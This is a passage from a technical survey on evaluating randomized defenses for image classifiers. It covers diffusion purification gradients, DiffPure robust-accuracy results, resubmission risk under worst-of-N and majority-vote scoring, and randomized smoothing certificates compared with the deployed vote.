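2. Take the last saved image before the output and rerun the final step, this time keeping the network's internal values.
3. Use these values to convert the gradient at the end of the step into the gradient at its start, then delete them.
4. Move back one step and repeat until the gradient reaches the input.

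With checkpointing, the network's internal values never take up more memory than one step requires. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* that checkpointing roughly doubled the computing time. In a test on an energy-based purifier, ordinary gradient computation ran out of memory after 150 steps, while checkpointing handled all 1,500.

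Du and colleagues also show how much the gradient matters when the number of draws stays the same. Both attacks averaged 20 draws per step and were scored on the same CIFAR-10 images with one fresh draw each. DiffPure kept 80.4% accuracy under BPDA and 43.5% under exact gradients. An energy-based purifier kept 44.1% and 8.4%, but it was a smoother version that Du and colleagues had trained themselves, so its result does not directly show how the original defense would perform.

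Checkpointing is exact only if the second run of each step repeats the first. Kassis and colleagues list several ways earlier code may have failed to do this. For example, a popular library rounds the time assigned to each step, so an attack that recalculates these times separately runs the network with slightly different ones. On one test image with DiffPure's usual settings, this mismatch made the error in the gradient about as large as the gradient itself. Kassis and colleagues infer that several earlier attacks probably used this library, but they do not show which published results the mismatch affected.

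Guided purifiers compare the image with the original input at every step to keep its content intact, so the input affects the output through each comparison. Kassis and colleagues report that all earlier attacks left these comparisons out of their gradients. One such defense, MimicDiffusion, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient, and it reported 92.67% robust accuracy. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing gradients, they measured 25.78%, even with a majority vote over 128 draws.

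### DiffPure's falling score

The table shows how published results for DiffPure changed as attacks improved. All are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, and nominally use one draw per attacked image.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues (2022) | adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim (2023) | through a shorter backward run | 48.28% |
| DiffAttack (2023) | adjoint, with extra loss terms | 46.88% |
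| Liu and colleagues (2024) | checkpointing | 62.11% |
| Kassis and colleagues | checkpointing, with faults corrected | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues (2026) | checkpointing | 45.69% |

The results come from different sets of test images. Nie and colleagues attacked 512 images, Kassis and colleagues 256, and Du and colleagues 510. Chance could move the 48.05% by about six points either way and the 45.69% by about four, so these two results are consistent, but the fall from 70.64% is far too large to be due to chance.

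The accuracies in this sequence do not fall steadily, partly because the attacks differ in how they count successes. Du and colleagues reran DiffAttack, saved its perturbations and tested each on one fresh draw of the defense's randomness. Accuracy was 55.49%, above the published 46.88%. They warn that stopping an attack at the first wrong answer overstates its success, because that answer may be due to chance.

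The same problem may affect the lowest figure that Kassis and colleagues report for a single draw, 35.16%. That figure comes from a larger classifier and an attack that ran for up to 100 steps and stopped as soon as it succeeded.

Kassis and colleagues attribute Liu and colleagues' figure of 62.11% to faulty gradients. Their own attack produced a lower figure in only 10 steps, so a longer search can't explain the difference. But the attack averaged 128 draws at each step, far more than usual, which may explain part of the difference. Approximate gradients also don't always give misleading results. To save memory, Lee and Kim's method shortens the backward run and computes the gradient of this shorter run, yet it produced almost the same figure as the exact gradients in *DiffBreak*.

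Du and colleagues found a similar drop on ImageNet, where they attacked 100 images at 4/255 and again scored one random draw per image. Accuracy was 24% with one classifier and 33% with another, compared with 40.93% and 44.39% in Nie and colleagues' original tests. With so few images, either new figure could be off by eight or nine points by chance.

For a single draw on CIFAR-10, the evidence supports a robust accuracy of at most about 45% for this classifier at this perturbation limit, and a better attack could lower that bound again.

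### When draws share no weakness

Averaging can also mislead an attacker who has perfect gradients and unlimited draws. Wang, Fu and colleagues made this objection in 2024 with DiffHammer, an attack on diffusion purification. According to Kassis and colleagues, DiffHammer assumes that the purifier's draws fall into two groups, one that the attacker can fool and one that it can't, and that gradients from the second group point the attack in the wrong direction.

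A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker can move an input left or right by up to 1. On 40% of draws, the classifier errs if the input moves at least 0.8 to the right, and the loss rises by 1 for each unit moved to the right. On the other 60%, the loss rises at the same rate to the left, but no allowed move causes an error. The average gradient is

0.4 × (+1) + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2,

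so EOT moves the input left as far as it can, where no draw errs. The evaluator records an error of 0, although a move to the right would give a per-draw error of 0.4. An attack that followed only the vulnerable draws would find it. DiffHammer therefore concentrates on the vulnerable group.

Kassis and colleagues reply that this remedy is unnecessary when the gradients are exact. They argue that the two groups are not fixed, because a perturbation changes the distribution of images that the purifier produces. In their proof, they write the average error as an integral over all the paths the purifier could take. The label that the classifier gives each final image does not depend on the input, so the input affects the error only through the probabilities of the paths. Following the exact averaged gradient therefore makes paths that end in a wrong label more likely.

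This proof is consistent with the example above. It shows that EOT follows the gradient of the average loss, but it does not guarantee that the search will reach the maximum. In the example, EOT follows that gradient away from the harmful perturbation. Experiments are needed to determine whether real purifiers behave the same way.

Kassis and colleagues ran both attacks with their corrected gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using a larger classifier. On DiffPure, accuracy by majority vote over ten draws was almost the same under DiffHammer (38.28%) and the standard attack (39.45%). On a guided purifier, DiffHammer was clearly the weaker attack, leaving accuracy at 25.39%, compared with 16.80% under the standard attack.

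DiffHammer beat the standard attack on DiffPure when a single wrong answer in ten draws counted as a success. It left 10.16% accuracy, compared with 17.19%, a difference of 18 images. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, but a gap this large would be unusual if the two attacks were equally strong. One would also expect this result if DiffHammer is good at finding perturbations that fool a minority of draws. Evaluators interested in occasional failures should therefore run both kinds of attack.

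### Diagnostic checks

An evaluator can detect many of these failures by testing the attack first. A good first check is to fix the random draw, give it to the attacker, and run ordinary PGD on the resulting deterministic classifier. If this attack fails, the likely causes are wrong gradients, too few steps, or a network that is robust without its randomness, and averaging over more draws will not help.

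The evaluator then restores the randomness and attacks again with EOT. Because (a) ≤ (b), true robust accuracy averaged over several fixed draws can't be higher against an attacker who knows the draw than against one who doesn't. If measured accuracy is clearly higher with fixed draws, the attack on the fixed version is too weak.

Next, the evaluator increases the number of draws per step until robust accuracy stops falling, and does the same with the number of steps. Gao and colleagues showed that the two can partly replace each other, so it helps to compare combinations with the same total number of gradient computations. They recommend tuning standard attacks first and adding more complicated methods only if needed. Sitawarin and colleagues also measure how well the individual gradients agree, for instance by the share of pixels where a single draw's gradient has the same sign as the average.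 If agreement is low, the attack needs more draws or a less noisy loss.

When accuracy stops falling under an attack, this shows only that the attack has reached its limit. Standard EOT left one defense with 70.8% accuracy, but a different loss and optimizer reduced it to 6.3%. Evaluators should therefore vary the loss and optimizer too.

The code that computes the gradients needs its own test. For a purifier, the evaluator can shorten the backward run until ordinary backpropagation fits in memory, then compare its gradient with the one from checkpointing. Du and colleagues found that the two gradients agreed to within about one part in a million. Kassis and colleagues also checked that every image recomputed for the gradient calculation exactly matched the original from the forward run.

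Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defense is hiding its gradients:

- A single gradient step works better than many.
- An attack without access to the model works better than one with access.
- The attack does not reach 100% success when the size of the perturbation is unlimited.
- Random sampling within the perturbation set finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger perturbation limit does not increase the success rate.

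With a randomized classifier, the fourth sign can appear by chance, because random sampling tries many perturbations and some will produce a wrong label only through an unlucky draw of the classifier's randomness. The evaluator should save any perturbation that seems to work and test it again on fresh draws before concluding that the gradient attack missed an adversarial example.

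## Repeated submissions and the rules for scoring a defense

A perturbation that fools a classifier on 5% of random draws will probably fail if the attacker submits it once. But an attacker who can resubmit the same input gets a new draw each time and may need only one error. Researchers disagree about whether a robustness score should count these occasional errors, and the same defense gets very different scores under their different rules.

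### The chance of at least one error

Let p be the per-draw error at an attacked input. If the draws are independent, N answers in a row are all correct with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the per-draw error probability p is 0.05, the chance of at least one error is 40% after 10 independent tries and 99.4% after 100. To keep that chance at 1% over 100 tries, p has to be about 0.0001.

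If every answer uses a fresh draw, the attacker gains nothing by switching between perturbations. When the perturbations used in N tries have per-draw error probabilities p₁ to p_N, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). This is largest when every try uses the perturbation with the highest per-draw error probability. The worst-case expected error (a) of an input therefore also determines its worst-case risk over N tries.

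Lucas and colleagues call this weakness the "nag factor", a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The attacker only has to see the label each time. The threat is most serious where queries are easy to make, failed attempts carry little risk, and one success is valuable. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that identifies users by face recognition and allows up to five attempts. Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters may keep no record of earlier attempts, in which case nothing limits the number of tries.

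### Why average accuracy is not enough

The formula applies to one input at a time. Suppose two systems both have 80% average accuracy under attack. The first always misclassifies the same 20% of inputs, so its accuracy is still 80% after ten tries. The second has a 20% chance of misclassifying each input on each draw, so it classifies only 0.8^10, or about 11%, of inputs correctly on all ten tries.

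If A is the average accuracy over single draws, the share of inputs that survive N tries lies between A^N and A. Let p be the chance that a single try fools the classifier on a given input. The share can't exceed A because (1 − p)^N is never larger than 1 − p. The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality, since (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p. The range is narrow when N is small and A is high, but for 100 tries at 80% it runs from practically zero to 80%.

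### Resubmitting images to a smoothed classifier

Lucas and colleagues measured how resubmission affects randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over n noisy copies. They made 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and recorded the label the classifier gave each copy. They then shuffled these labels into groups of n and counted the most frequent label in each group as one answer. With n = 100, this gave 1,000 answers per image. The share of correct answers, raised to the power N, estimates the chance that the image is classified correctly in all N submissions.

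The fixed-seed version, tested for comparison, needed only one answer per image. As the number of tries grew, its accuracy stayed constant, while the randomized version's accuracy fell below it. This happened for every number of copies (n) tested, including the 100 used in the original work on smoothing.

They describe no adversarial perturbation in this experiment, so it shows what share of ordinary images sometimes get a wrong answer. It may also understate the problem over many tries. An image with an error rate of 0.0005 per answer has a 61% chance of showing no errors in 1,000 answers and would then count as perfectly safe, even though an attacker with 1,000 tries would succeed 39% of the time.

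### Is a fixed seed always safer?

Lucas and colleagues conclude that a randomized classifier is always more vulnerable to a persistent attacker than its fixed-seed version. In the notation used here, they argue that for each input separately, (1 − p)^N can't exceed q, the accuracy of the fixed-seed version.

For a single input, however, q is either 1 or 0, because a fixed draw is always right or always wrong. Suppose p = 0.1 and the attacker has ten tries. The randomized version has a 35% chance of surviving all ten. The fixed-seed version always survives with 90% of seeds and always fails with the other 10%, so the claim is false for that 10%, where fresh draws would have done better. The claim is true on average over seeds, because the average of q is 1 − p, which is never less than (1 − p)^N.

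Averaging over many inputs doesn't necessarily remove this exception, since one seed may be bad for many inputs. If the classifier gets every input wrong under one seed in ten, then on average one in ten operators who fix the seed will have a system with 0% accuracy.

The claim also holds only if the attacker keeps resubmitting the same input. The classifier described earlier picks one of three models, and a different perturbation fools each one. If the operator picks a model once and keeps it, an attacker who can't see the choice can try δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ in turn and will succeed by the third try. If the system picks a new model for each answer, the probability of succeeding within three tries is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Picking a new model each time is safer here because the attacker learns nothing about the next pick from a failed attempt.

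Both effects may apply to DiffPure. In the test by Lucas and colleagues, an attacker who optimized the perturbation reduced accuracy to 67% with one fixed seed and to 88% with fresh noise. If the errors behind the 88% were spread evenly across all inputs, accuracy with fresh noise would be 68% after three tries and 60% after four, which is worse than with the fixed seed. If the errors were concentrated on a few inputs, accuracy would take more tries to drop below 67%, or would never do so.

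### Three ways to score the same draws

Suppose an evaluator attacks S inputs, saves one perturbed version of each, and classifies each version N times. Let eᵢⱼ be 1 if draw i gives the wrong label for input j, and 0 otherwise. Let vⱼ be 1 if the most frequent label over the N draws is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The three common scores are:

- Average: 1 − (1/NS) Σⱼ Σᵢ eᵢⱼ
- Worst-of-N: 1 − (1/S) Σⱼ maxᵢ eᵢⱼ
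- Majority-vote: 1 − (1/S) Σⱼ vⱼ

If a classifier gets an input wrong in three of ten draws, that input counts as 0.7 toward the average score, 0 toward the worst-of-10 score, and 1 toward the majority-vote score. The worst-of-N score is never higher than the other two. The average can be higher or lower than the majority-vote score, because voting raises the score on inputs that most draws classify correctly and lowers it on inputs that most draws get wrong.

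The average score applies when the system uses one draw per answer and the attacker has one try. The worst-of-N score applies to the same system when the attacker has N tries. The majority-vote score applies when the system uses N draws per answer and the attacker has one try.

Wang and colleagues scored diffusion purification defenses with ten draws per image. The table gives their results for DiffPure without an attack and under their own attack with a limit of 4/255.

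| Data set | No attack, average | No attack, worst-of-10 | Attacked, average | Attacked, worst-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.98% | 76.56% | 66.62% | 35.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.18% | 26.52% | 27.83% | 4.69% |
| ImageNette | 97.03% | 95.31% | 38.36% | 31.25% |

On CIFAR-10, nearly a quarter of the unaltered photographs got at least one wrong label in ten draws. Someone with no knowledge of adversarial attacks could produce these errors by resubmitting an ordinary photograph. The errors were also spread unevenly across images. If they had been spread evenly at the same average accuracy, worst-of-10 accuracy on unaltered images would be 39% for CIFAR-10 and 74% for ImageNette. The measured 95.31% for ImageNette means that most of its errors came from a few images that DiffPure often gets wrong.

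Adding a randomized defense can make a robust classifier less robust. Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of a deterministic network that had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own at 8/255. Across four attacks, the combination's lowest average score was 51.75%, and its lowest worst-of-10 score was 35.15%.

Kassis and colleagues compared worst-of-N with the majority vote, using the standard attack with corrected gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

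| Draws | DiffPure, worst-of-N | DiffPure, vote | Guided purifier, worst-of-N | Guided purifier, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

With ten draws, the same attack on DiffPure leaves 17.19% accuracy under worst-of-N scoring and 39.45% under the vote. Increasing the number of draws to 128 raised the vote score but barely changed worst-of-N. Worst-of-128 cannot exceed worst-of-10 on the same perturbed images, but the perturbations differed here because the attack was rerun with more draws per gradient. About 17% of the images seem to resist this attack on nearly every draw.

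Kassis and colleagues reject the average score, partly because a few fragile inputs could dominate it. This objection is weak, since every input has the same weight in all three scores, and one image out of 256 can change any of them by at most 0.4 points. They also object that the average doesn't separate how often draws fail from how many inputs are vulnerable. That is a real limitation, but an evaluator can address it by also reporting how the per-draw errors vary across inputs.

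### Estimating robustness to M tries from N draws

An evaluator may want to estimate an input's chance of surviving M tries from only N draws. If n of the N draws were wrong, the obvious estimate of p is n/N, so the estimated chance of survival is (1 − n/N)^M. Wang and colleagues prove that this estimate is too high on average if N is at most M. Jensen's inequality gives the same result for any N, as long as M is at least 2 and p is strictly between 0 and 1.

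The bias can be large. With p = 0.05, an input has a 60% chance of surviving ten tries. An estimate of that chance from one draw averages 95%, because it is 100% if the draw survives and 0% if it fails. An estimate from ten draws still averages 72%.

Wang and colleagues also prove that an unbiased estimate exists only if N is at least M. One way to see this is that the expected value of any estimate from N draws is a polynomial in p of degree at most N, while the target, (1 − p)^M, has degree M. If N is large enough, the unbiased estimate with the lowest variance is

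C(N − M, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the probability that M draws picked at random from the N contain no errors. For example, with 2 errors in 20 draws, the estimated chance of surviving ten tries is 45/190, or 24%, whereas the obvious estimate gives 35%. When N = M, the formula gives 1 if there were no errors and 0 otherwise, which is the worst-of-N score.

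*DiffHammer* reports that a single draw overestimates DiffPure's robustness to ten tries by 17.9 points, but its main text lists the estimate as 41.7% and the true value as 59.6%. The estimate should be the larger number, and the proof in the appendix confirms that a single draw overestimates robustness. The two values seem to be either swapped or attack success rates rather than robustness. The single draw overestimates robustness by 17.9 points in both cases.

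Wang and colleagues recommend using at least as many draws as the attacker has tries. This is practical for a login system that allows five attempts, but not for a filter that anyone can query without limit. Suppose the operator wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that an attacked input has at most a 1% chance of failing at least once in 100 tries. The chance of failure per try, p, would have to be at most about 0.0001, and the evaluator would need roughly 30,000 draws without an error to show this. Kassis and colleagues report that DiffPure takes 26.5 seconds to purify a batch of 128 copies of a CIFAR-10 image on a data-center GPU. At that speed, 30,000 draws would take about 1.7 hours for one image and 18 days for 256 images.

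### The case for scoring the expected classifier

*DiffHammer* treats any wrong draw as a possible breach, but *Stochastic Security* argues that an evaluation should not count errors caused by chance alone. A randomized classifier might label an image correctly on average but occasionally get it wrong, even if the perturbation had no effect. A fair evaluation should therefore score the expected classifier, which gives every input one definite label.

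The experiments in *Stochastic Security* used an energy-based purifier. Many images got varying labels when the system averaged about 10 draws but were consistently classified correctly when it averaged about 150. Using 150 draws at every attack step would have taken too much compute, so the evaluation had two stages. After each step, it averaged 15 draws, which the attack needed for its gradient anyway. If the resulting label was wrong, it averaged 150 new draws and counted the attack as successful only if the new label was also wrong.

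In their May 2026 study, Du and colleagues also treat the expected classifier as the system to score. They approximate it by averaging 50 draws and report single-draw results alongside. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for DiffPure on 510 images.

| Attack | 1 draw | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.00% | 93.33% |
| Exact gradients, 8/255 per pixel | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| Exact gradients, Euclidean length 0.5 | 70.00% | 77.65% |
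| Approximate gradients (BPDA), 8/255 per pixel | 80.39% | 86.08% |

Averaging makes the more common outcome on each image more certain. It raised accuracy when there was no attack and under the two attacks that left most images with the correct label. It lowered accuracy under the strongest attack because more images moved from mostly wrong to always wrong than from mostly right to always right.

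More draws also make the result more repeatable. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with a single draw, and ranged from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50 draws.

The argument for the expected classifier doesn't apply to a system that returns a single draw, because an intruder who gets past a face recognition system benefits equally whether the perturbation or luck let them through. An evaluator can separate the effect of the perturbation from luck by also reporting worst-of-N accuracy on unaltered inputs. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 accuracy is 76.56% on unaltered inputs and 35.16% under attack, so the attack accounts for the difference between them.

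### Lucky draws during an attack

The two sides also differ on when to count a success. An attack may change the perturbation a hundred times or more, and many evaluations test the input after every step and stop at the first wrong label, so one chance error can count as a success. Suppose an image has a per-draw error of 0.01 and the attack never raises it. With one draw after each of 100 steps, the evaluation has a 63% chance of recording the image as broken, although each submission of the saved image to the real system would succeed only 1% of the time. With ten draws per step, the evaluation is almost certain to record the image as broken.

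Du and colleagues therefore separate the attack from the scoring. They save the perturbed images and classify them later on fresh draws. They score the final image or the one with the highest loss. Scoring the image that produced the first wrong label would give a less stable result, because the loss at that point is typically much lower than later in the attack. For the energy-based purifier, scoring took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation, so it is practical to repeat the scoring with different numbers of draws.

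Rescoring DiffAttack in this way raised DiffPure's accuracy from the published 46.88% to 55.49% with one fresh draw and to 61.57% with 50 draws. A second diffusion defense rose from the reported 54.69% to 64.70% with one draw and 67.65% with 50. The original tests used different images, which may explain part of the change.

The same selection affects the worst-of-10 figure of 17.19% from Kassis and colleagues. Their attack made ten draws at every step, for up to 100 steps, and stopped at the first error, so it could make up to 1,000 draws per image. In another test with the same purifier and classifier, they ran the attack for 20 steps and made 20 draws on the final image only. Accuracy was then 35.16%, even though 20 draws is twice what worst-of-10 allows. The shorter attack accounts for some of the difference, but 17.19% probably understates accuracy against an attacker who has ten tries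 with one prepared image.

Selection may also explain why voting seemed to help in one study and hurt in the other. Kassis and colleagues found that DiffPure's accuracy rose from 35.16% with one draw to 39.45% with a vote of ten, while Du and colleagues found that it fell from 45.69% to 42.75% with 50 draws. The 35.16% comes from an attack that stopped at the first wrong draw, which lowers a single-draw score much more than a score based on many draws. The studies also used different classifiers, so this explanation is tentative.

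Taking a majority vote over a few draws does not prevent the problem. If a classifier mislabels an image on 30% of draws, always with the same wrong label, at least six of ten draws will be wrong 4.7% of the time. An evaluation that repeats this vote after each of 100 steps would almost certainly record a failure. *Stochastic Security* uses 150 draws and still attributes some of the successes late in a long attack to leftover randomness.

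Wang and colleagues test each new perturbation on draws that the attack has not yet used, and argue that this prevents information from leaking into the score. But their algorithm reports the lowest score across all steps. Suppose an attack runs for 150 steps with ten draws per step, and the per-draw error stays at 0.1. There is an 85% chance that at least one step will have four or more errors, and the algorithm would then report a robustness of 60% or less for an input whose true robustness is 90%.

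The remedy is the same for all three scores:

1. Run the attack and save one perturbed version of each input, or several candidates.
2. If there are several candidates, choose the one with the most errors on a new batch of draws.
3. Discard those draws and classify the chosen version on another new batch.
4. Calculate the score from this last batch only.

An attacker can also choose among candidates by running a private copy of the model, so the evaluator should search as hard as possible in steps 1 and 2 for a candidate with a high per-draw error. The final batch only keeps a lucky result in that search from counting as a success.

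### How much a vote helps

A defender can reduce the risk from resubmission by taking several draws for every answer and returning the majority label. Suppose one wrong label competes with the correct one, which is the worst case for the defender at a given p. With an odd number of draws K, the vote is wrong when more than half of the draws are wrong:

vote error = Σ from k = (K+1)/2 to K of C(K, k) p^k (1 − p)^(K−k).

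With p = 0.3 and 11 draws, the vote is wrong 7.8% of the time. If the attacker can submit the input ten times, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − (1 − 0.078)^10, or 56%. The table gives the chance of at least one wrong answer after one submission and after ten.

| Per-draw error | No vote: 1 try / 10 tries | 11 draws: 1 try / 10 tries | 101 draws: 1 try / 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% / 65% | 0.03% / 0.3% | below 0.001% / below 0.001% |
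| 0.30 | 30% / 97% | 7.8% / 56% | 0.001% / 0.01% |
| 0.45 | 45% / 99.7% | 37% / 99% | 16% / 82% |
| 0.60 | 60% / 99.99% | 75% / nearly 100% | 98% / nearly 100% |

At a per-draw error of 0.3, a majority vote over 101 draws almost eliminates the risk from resubmission. At 0.45, the attacker still has an 82% chance of getting at least one wrong vote in ten tries, although the expected classifier gets this input right. Above 0.5, more draws make the vote more likely to be wrong. A majority-vote score can therefore hide a large resubmission risk if many attacked inputs have per-draw errors just below 0.5. If the attacker can resubmit, the evaluator should apply worst-of-N to the majority votes, not to single draws.

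Running time may grow more slowly than the number of draws, because a GPU can process them together. On CIFAR-10, Kassis and colleagues measured 5.3 seconds for one purification, 6.5 seconds for ten and 26.5 seconds for 128. On ImageNet, one took about 7 seconds and eight took about 25.

A vote also has to average over all the randomness in the system. DiffSmooth, another purification defense, purifies an image once with random noise, then adds more noise to several copies of the result and takes a vote. In the version Wang and colleagues tested, the vote did not average over the purification noise. With one of its two settings, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 70.31% on average but 42.19% under worst-of-10.

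Voting also does not help against a perturbation that fools most draws. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighboring pixels, which purification noise masks less easily than changes to individual pixels. The attack left DiffPure with at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with a vote over 128 draws. It limits perturbations by a measure of visual similarity instead of a maximum change per pixel, so this result does not replace the scores at 8/255.

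## Randomized smoothing: what its certificate says and what the deployed system does

Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack can only give an upper bound. The lower bound comes from a proof that no perturbation within a certain radius changes the label. However, the proof applies to an ideal classifier that votes over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. A real system may use only 100 copies, and near the edge of the certified radius it can return the certified label only slightly more than half the time.

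### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the label c with the largest Pr_ε[ f(x + ε) = c ].

The Gaussian noise ε changes each color value independently, with standard deviation σ. Color values run from 0 to 1 here, so σ = 0.5 is half the range. The classifier g is defined by an expectation over all draws of ε, so g itself is deterministic.

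Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the label g(x). If p is above 1/2, the theorem states that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ with Euclidean length ‖δ‖ below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For p = 0.933, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.5, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.75.

The proof looks for the classifier that would make things worst:

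1. Suppose all we know about f is that it gives the label g(x) to a share p of the noisy copies of x.
2. The perturbation moves the center of the noise from x to x + δ. Points far out in the direction of δ become more likely, and points on the opposite side become less likely.
3. The least favorable f therefore makes all its errors at the points farthest out in the direction of δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, shows that no other arrangement is worse.
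4. This f is a linear classifier, so only the distance along δ matters. The probability that it still returns the label g(x) is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
5. That probability is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σ Φ⁻¹(p).

The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so f may be a network of any size or even a random function. If only p is known, no larger radius can be certified. The true radius for a particular network may be much larger, though, so a small certified radius is not evidence that an attack exists. For example, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed version never changes its label, even though its certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero.

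The theorem also has a two-sided form, which uses the probability p_B of the second most likely label:

R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ].

With p = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, this gives 0.77σ, compared with 0.25σ for the one-sided form. Cohen and colleagues still use the one-sided form in practice because they found that most of the remaining probability usually goes to a single runner-up class.

### How the procedure certifies an input

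Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent label, ĉ, as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the label ĉ.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower confidence bound on p. The method, due to Clopper and Pearson, gives a bound that exceeds the true p with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001.
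4. If the lower bound is above 1/2, return ĉ and the radius that the theorem gives for that bound. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be new because the guess favors a label that was lucky in the first.

The number of copies limits the radius even if f labels every copy correctly. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), the value at which n agreements in a row would have probability α. The table uses α = 0.001.

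| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Certified radius | Radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous copies. With 100 copies, a single dissenting label reduces the radius from 1.50σ to 1.35σ.

### What the certificate guarantees

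For one input x, the guarantee is

Pr over the certification samples [ CERTIFY abstains, or g(x + δ) = ĉ for every ‖δ‖ < R ] ≥ 1 − α.

Unless the noise samples were unrepresentative, the certificate covers every perturbation within the radius at once, including any that a future attack might find. The risk that the evaluator drew such samples is α, which is unrelated to the share of perturbations that succeed. If ĉ is the true label, the certificate establishes claim (e) for this input with confidence 1 − α.

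A smoothed classifier can return the same wrong label everywhere within the certified radius, so the certificate does not show that the predicted label ĉ is correct. Cohen and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which CERTIFY returns the true label and a radius of at least a stated r.

An operator can also run CERTIFY on inputs as they arrive. A received input may already be perturbed, but if the original lies within R of it, g gives both the same label. An attacker can still push an input toward a decision boundary so that CERTIFY abstains.

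### The deployed vote near the edge of the radius

Cohen and colleagues answer queries with a procedure called PREDICT, which takes less computation. It classifies n noisy copies of the input and compares the counts of the two most frequent labels. It abstains if a fair coin could plausibly have produced the difference, and otherwise returns the leading label. The probability that it returns a label other than g(x) is at most α. With α = 0.001 and 100 copies, PREDICT always returns a label assigned to 67 or more copies, and with only two labels, 67 is the minimum.

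On unattacked ImageNet photographs, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain much more often. Cohen and colleagues warn that a perturbation just inside the certified radius can leave the leading label with barely more than half the votes.

Step 4 of the proof shows how large this effect can be. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.933, the certified radius is 0.75. The table assumes two labels and the least favorable classifier the theorem allows, so a real network may do better.

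| Length of perturbation | One noisy copy gets the certified label | That label wins a plain vote of 100 | PREDICT returns that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.25 | 84% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.50 | 69% | over 99.99% | 72% |
| 0.65 | 58% | 93% | 4% |
| 0.74 | 51% | 52% | under 0.1% |

For a perturbation of length 0.74, the ideal classifier is certain to return the certified label. A plain vote over 100 noisy copies returns it 52% of the time, ties 8% of the time and returns the wrong label 40% of the time. PREDICT avoids most of those errors by abstaining on almost every query. An operator who publishes a radius of 0.75 for either system is therefore describing the ideal classifier rather than the deployed one.

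### A radius that covers the deployed vote

The same bound gives a smaller radius within which the real vote is reliable. Let q be the probability that one noisy copy of the perturbed input gets the certified label, so that

q ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The vote can fail only if at most half of the n copies get that label. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample can stray from its average, bounds the probability of this by exp(−2n(q − 1/2)²) when q is above 1/2. To keep the probability at or below a chosen β, q has to be at least 1/2 + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). Solving for the length of δ gives the radius

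r_n = σ [ Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹( 1/2 + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)) ) ].

For σ = 0.5, p = 0.933 and β = 0.001, the radius r_n is 0.51 with 100 copies, 0.68 with 1,000 and 0.73 with 10,000. These values use Hoeffding's inequality, which is somewhat conservative. An exact binomial calculation raises the radius for 100 copies to about 0.55. If the system uses PREDICT and an abstention also counts as a failure, the radius for 100 copies is only about 0.33.

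The operator can now claim that, with probability at least 1 − α over the certification samples, the deployed system meets the following bound. For every perturbation of length up to r_n, a fresh vote over n copies fails to return the certified label with probability at most β. If that label is correct, this is claim (c) with τ = β. This guarantee requires that the attacker cannot predict or influence the noise in the vote.

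Voting over few copies reduces the radius by an amount that does not depend on p. For 100 copies and β = 0.001, the reduction is about 0.48σ. An operator can therefore certify offline with 100,000 copies, answer queries with 100, and keep most of the radius. If σ = 0.5 and all 100,000 copies agree, the radius falls from 1.91 to 1.66.

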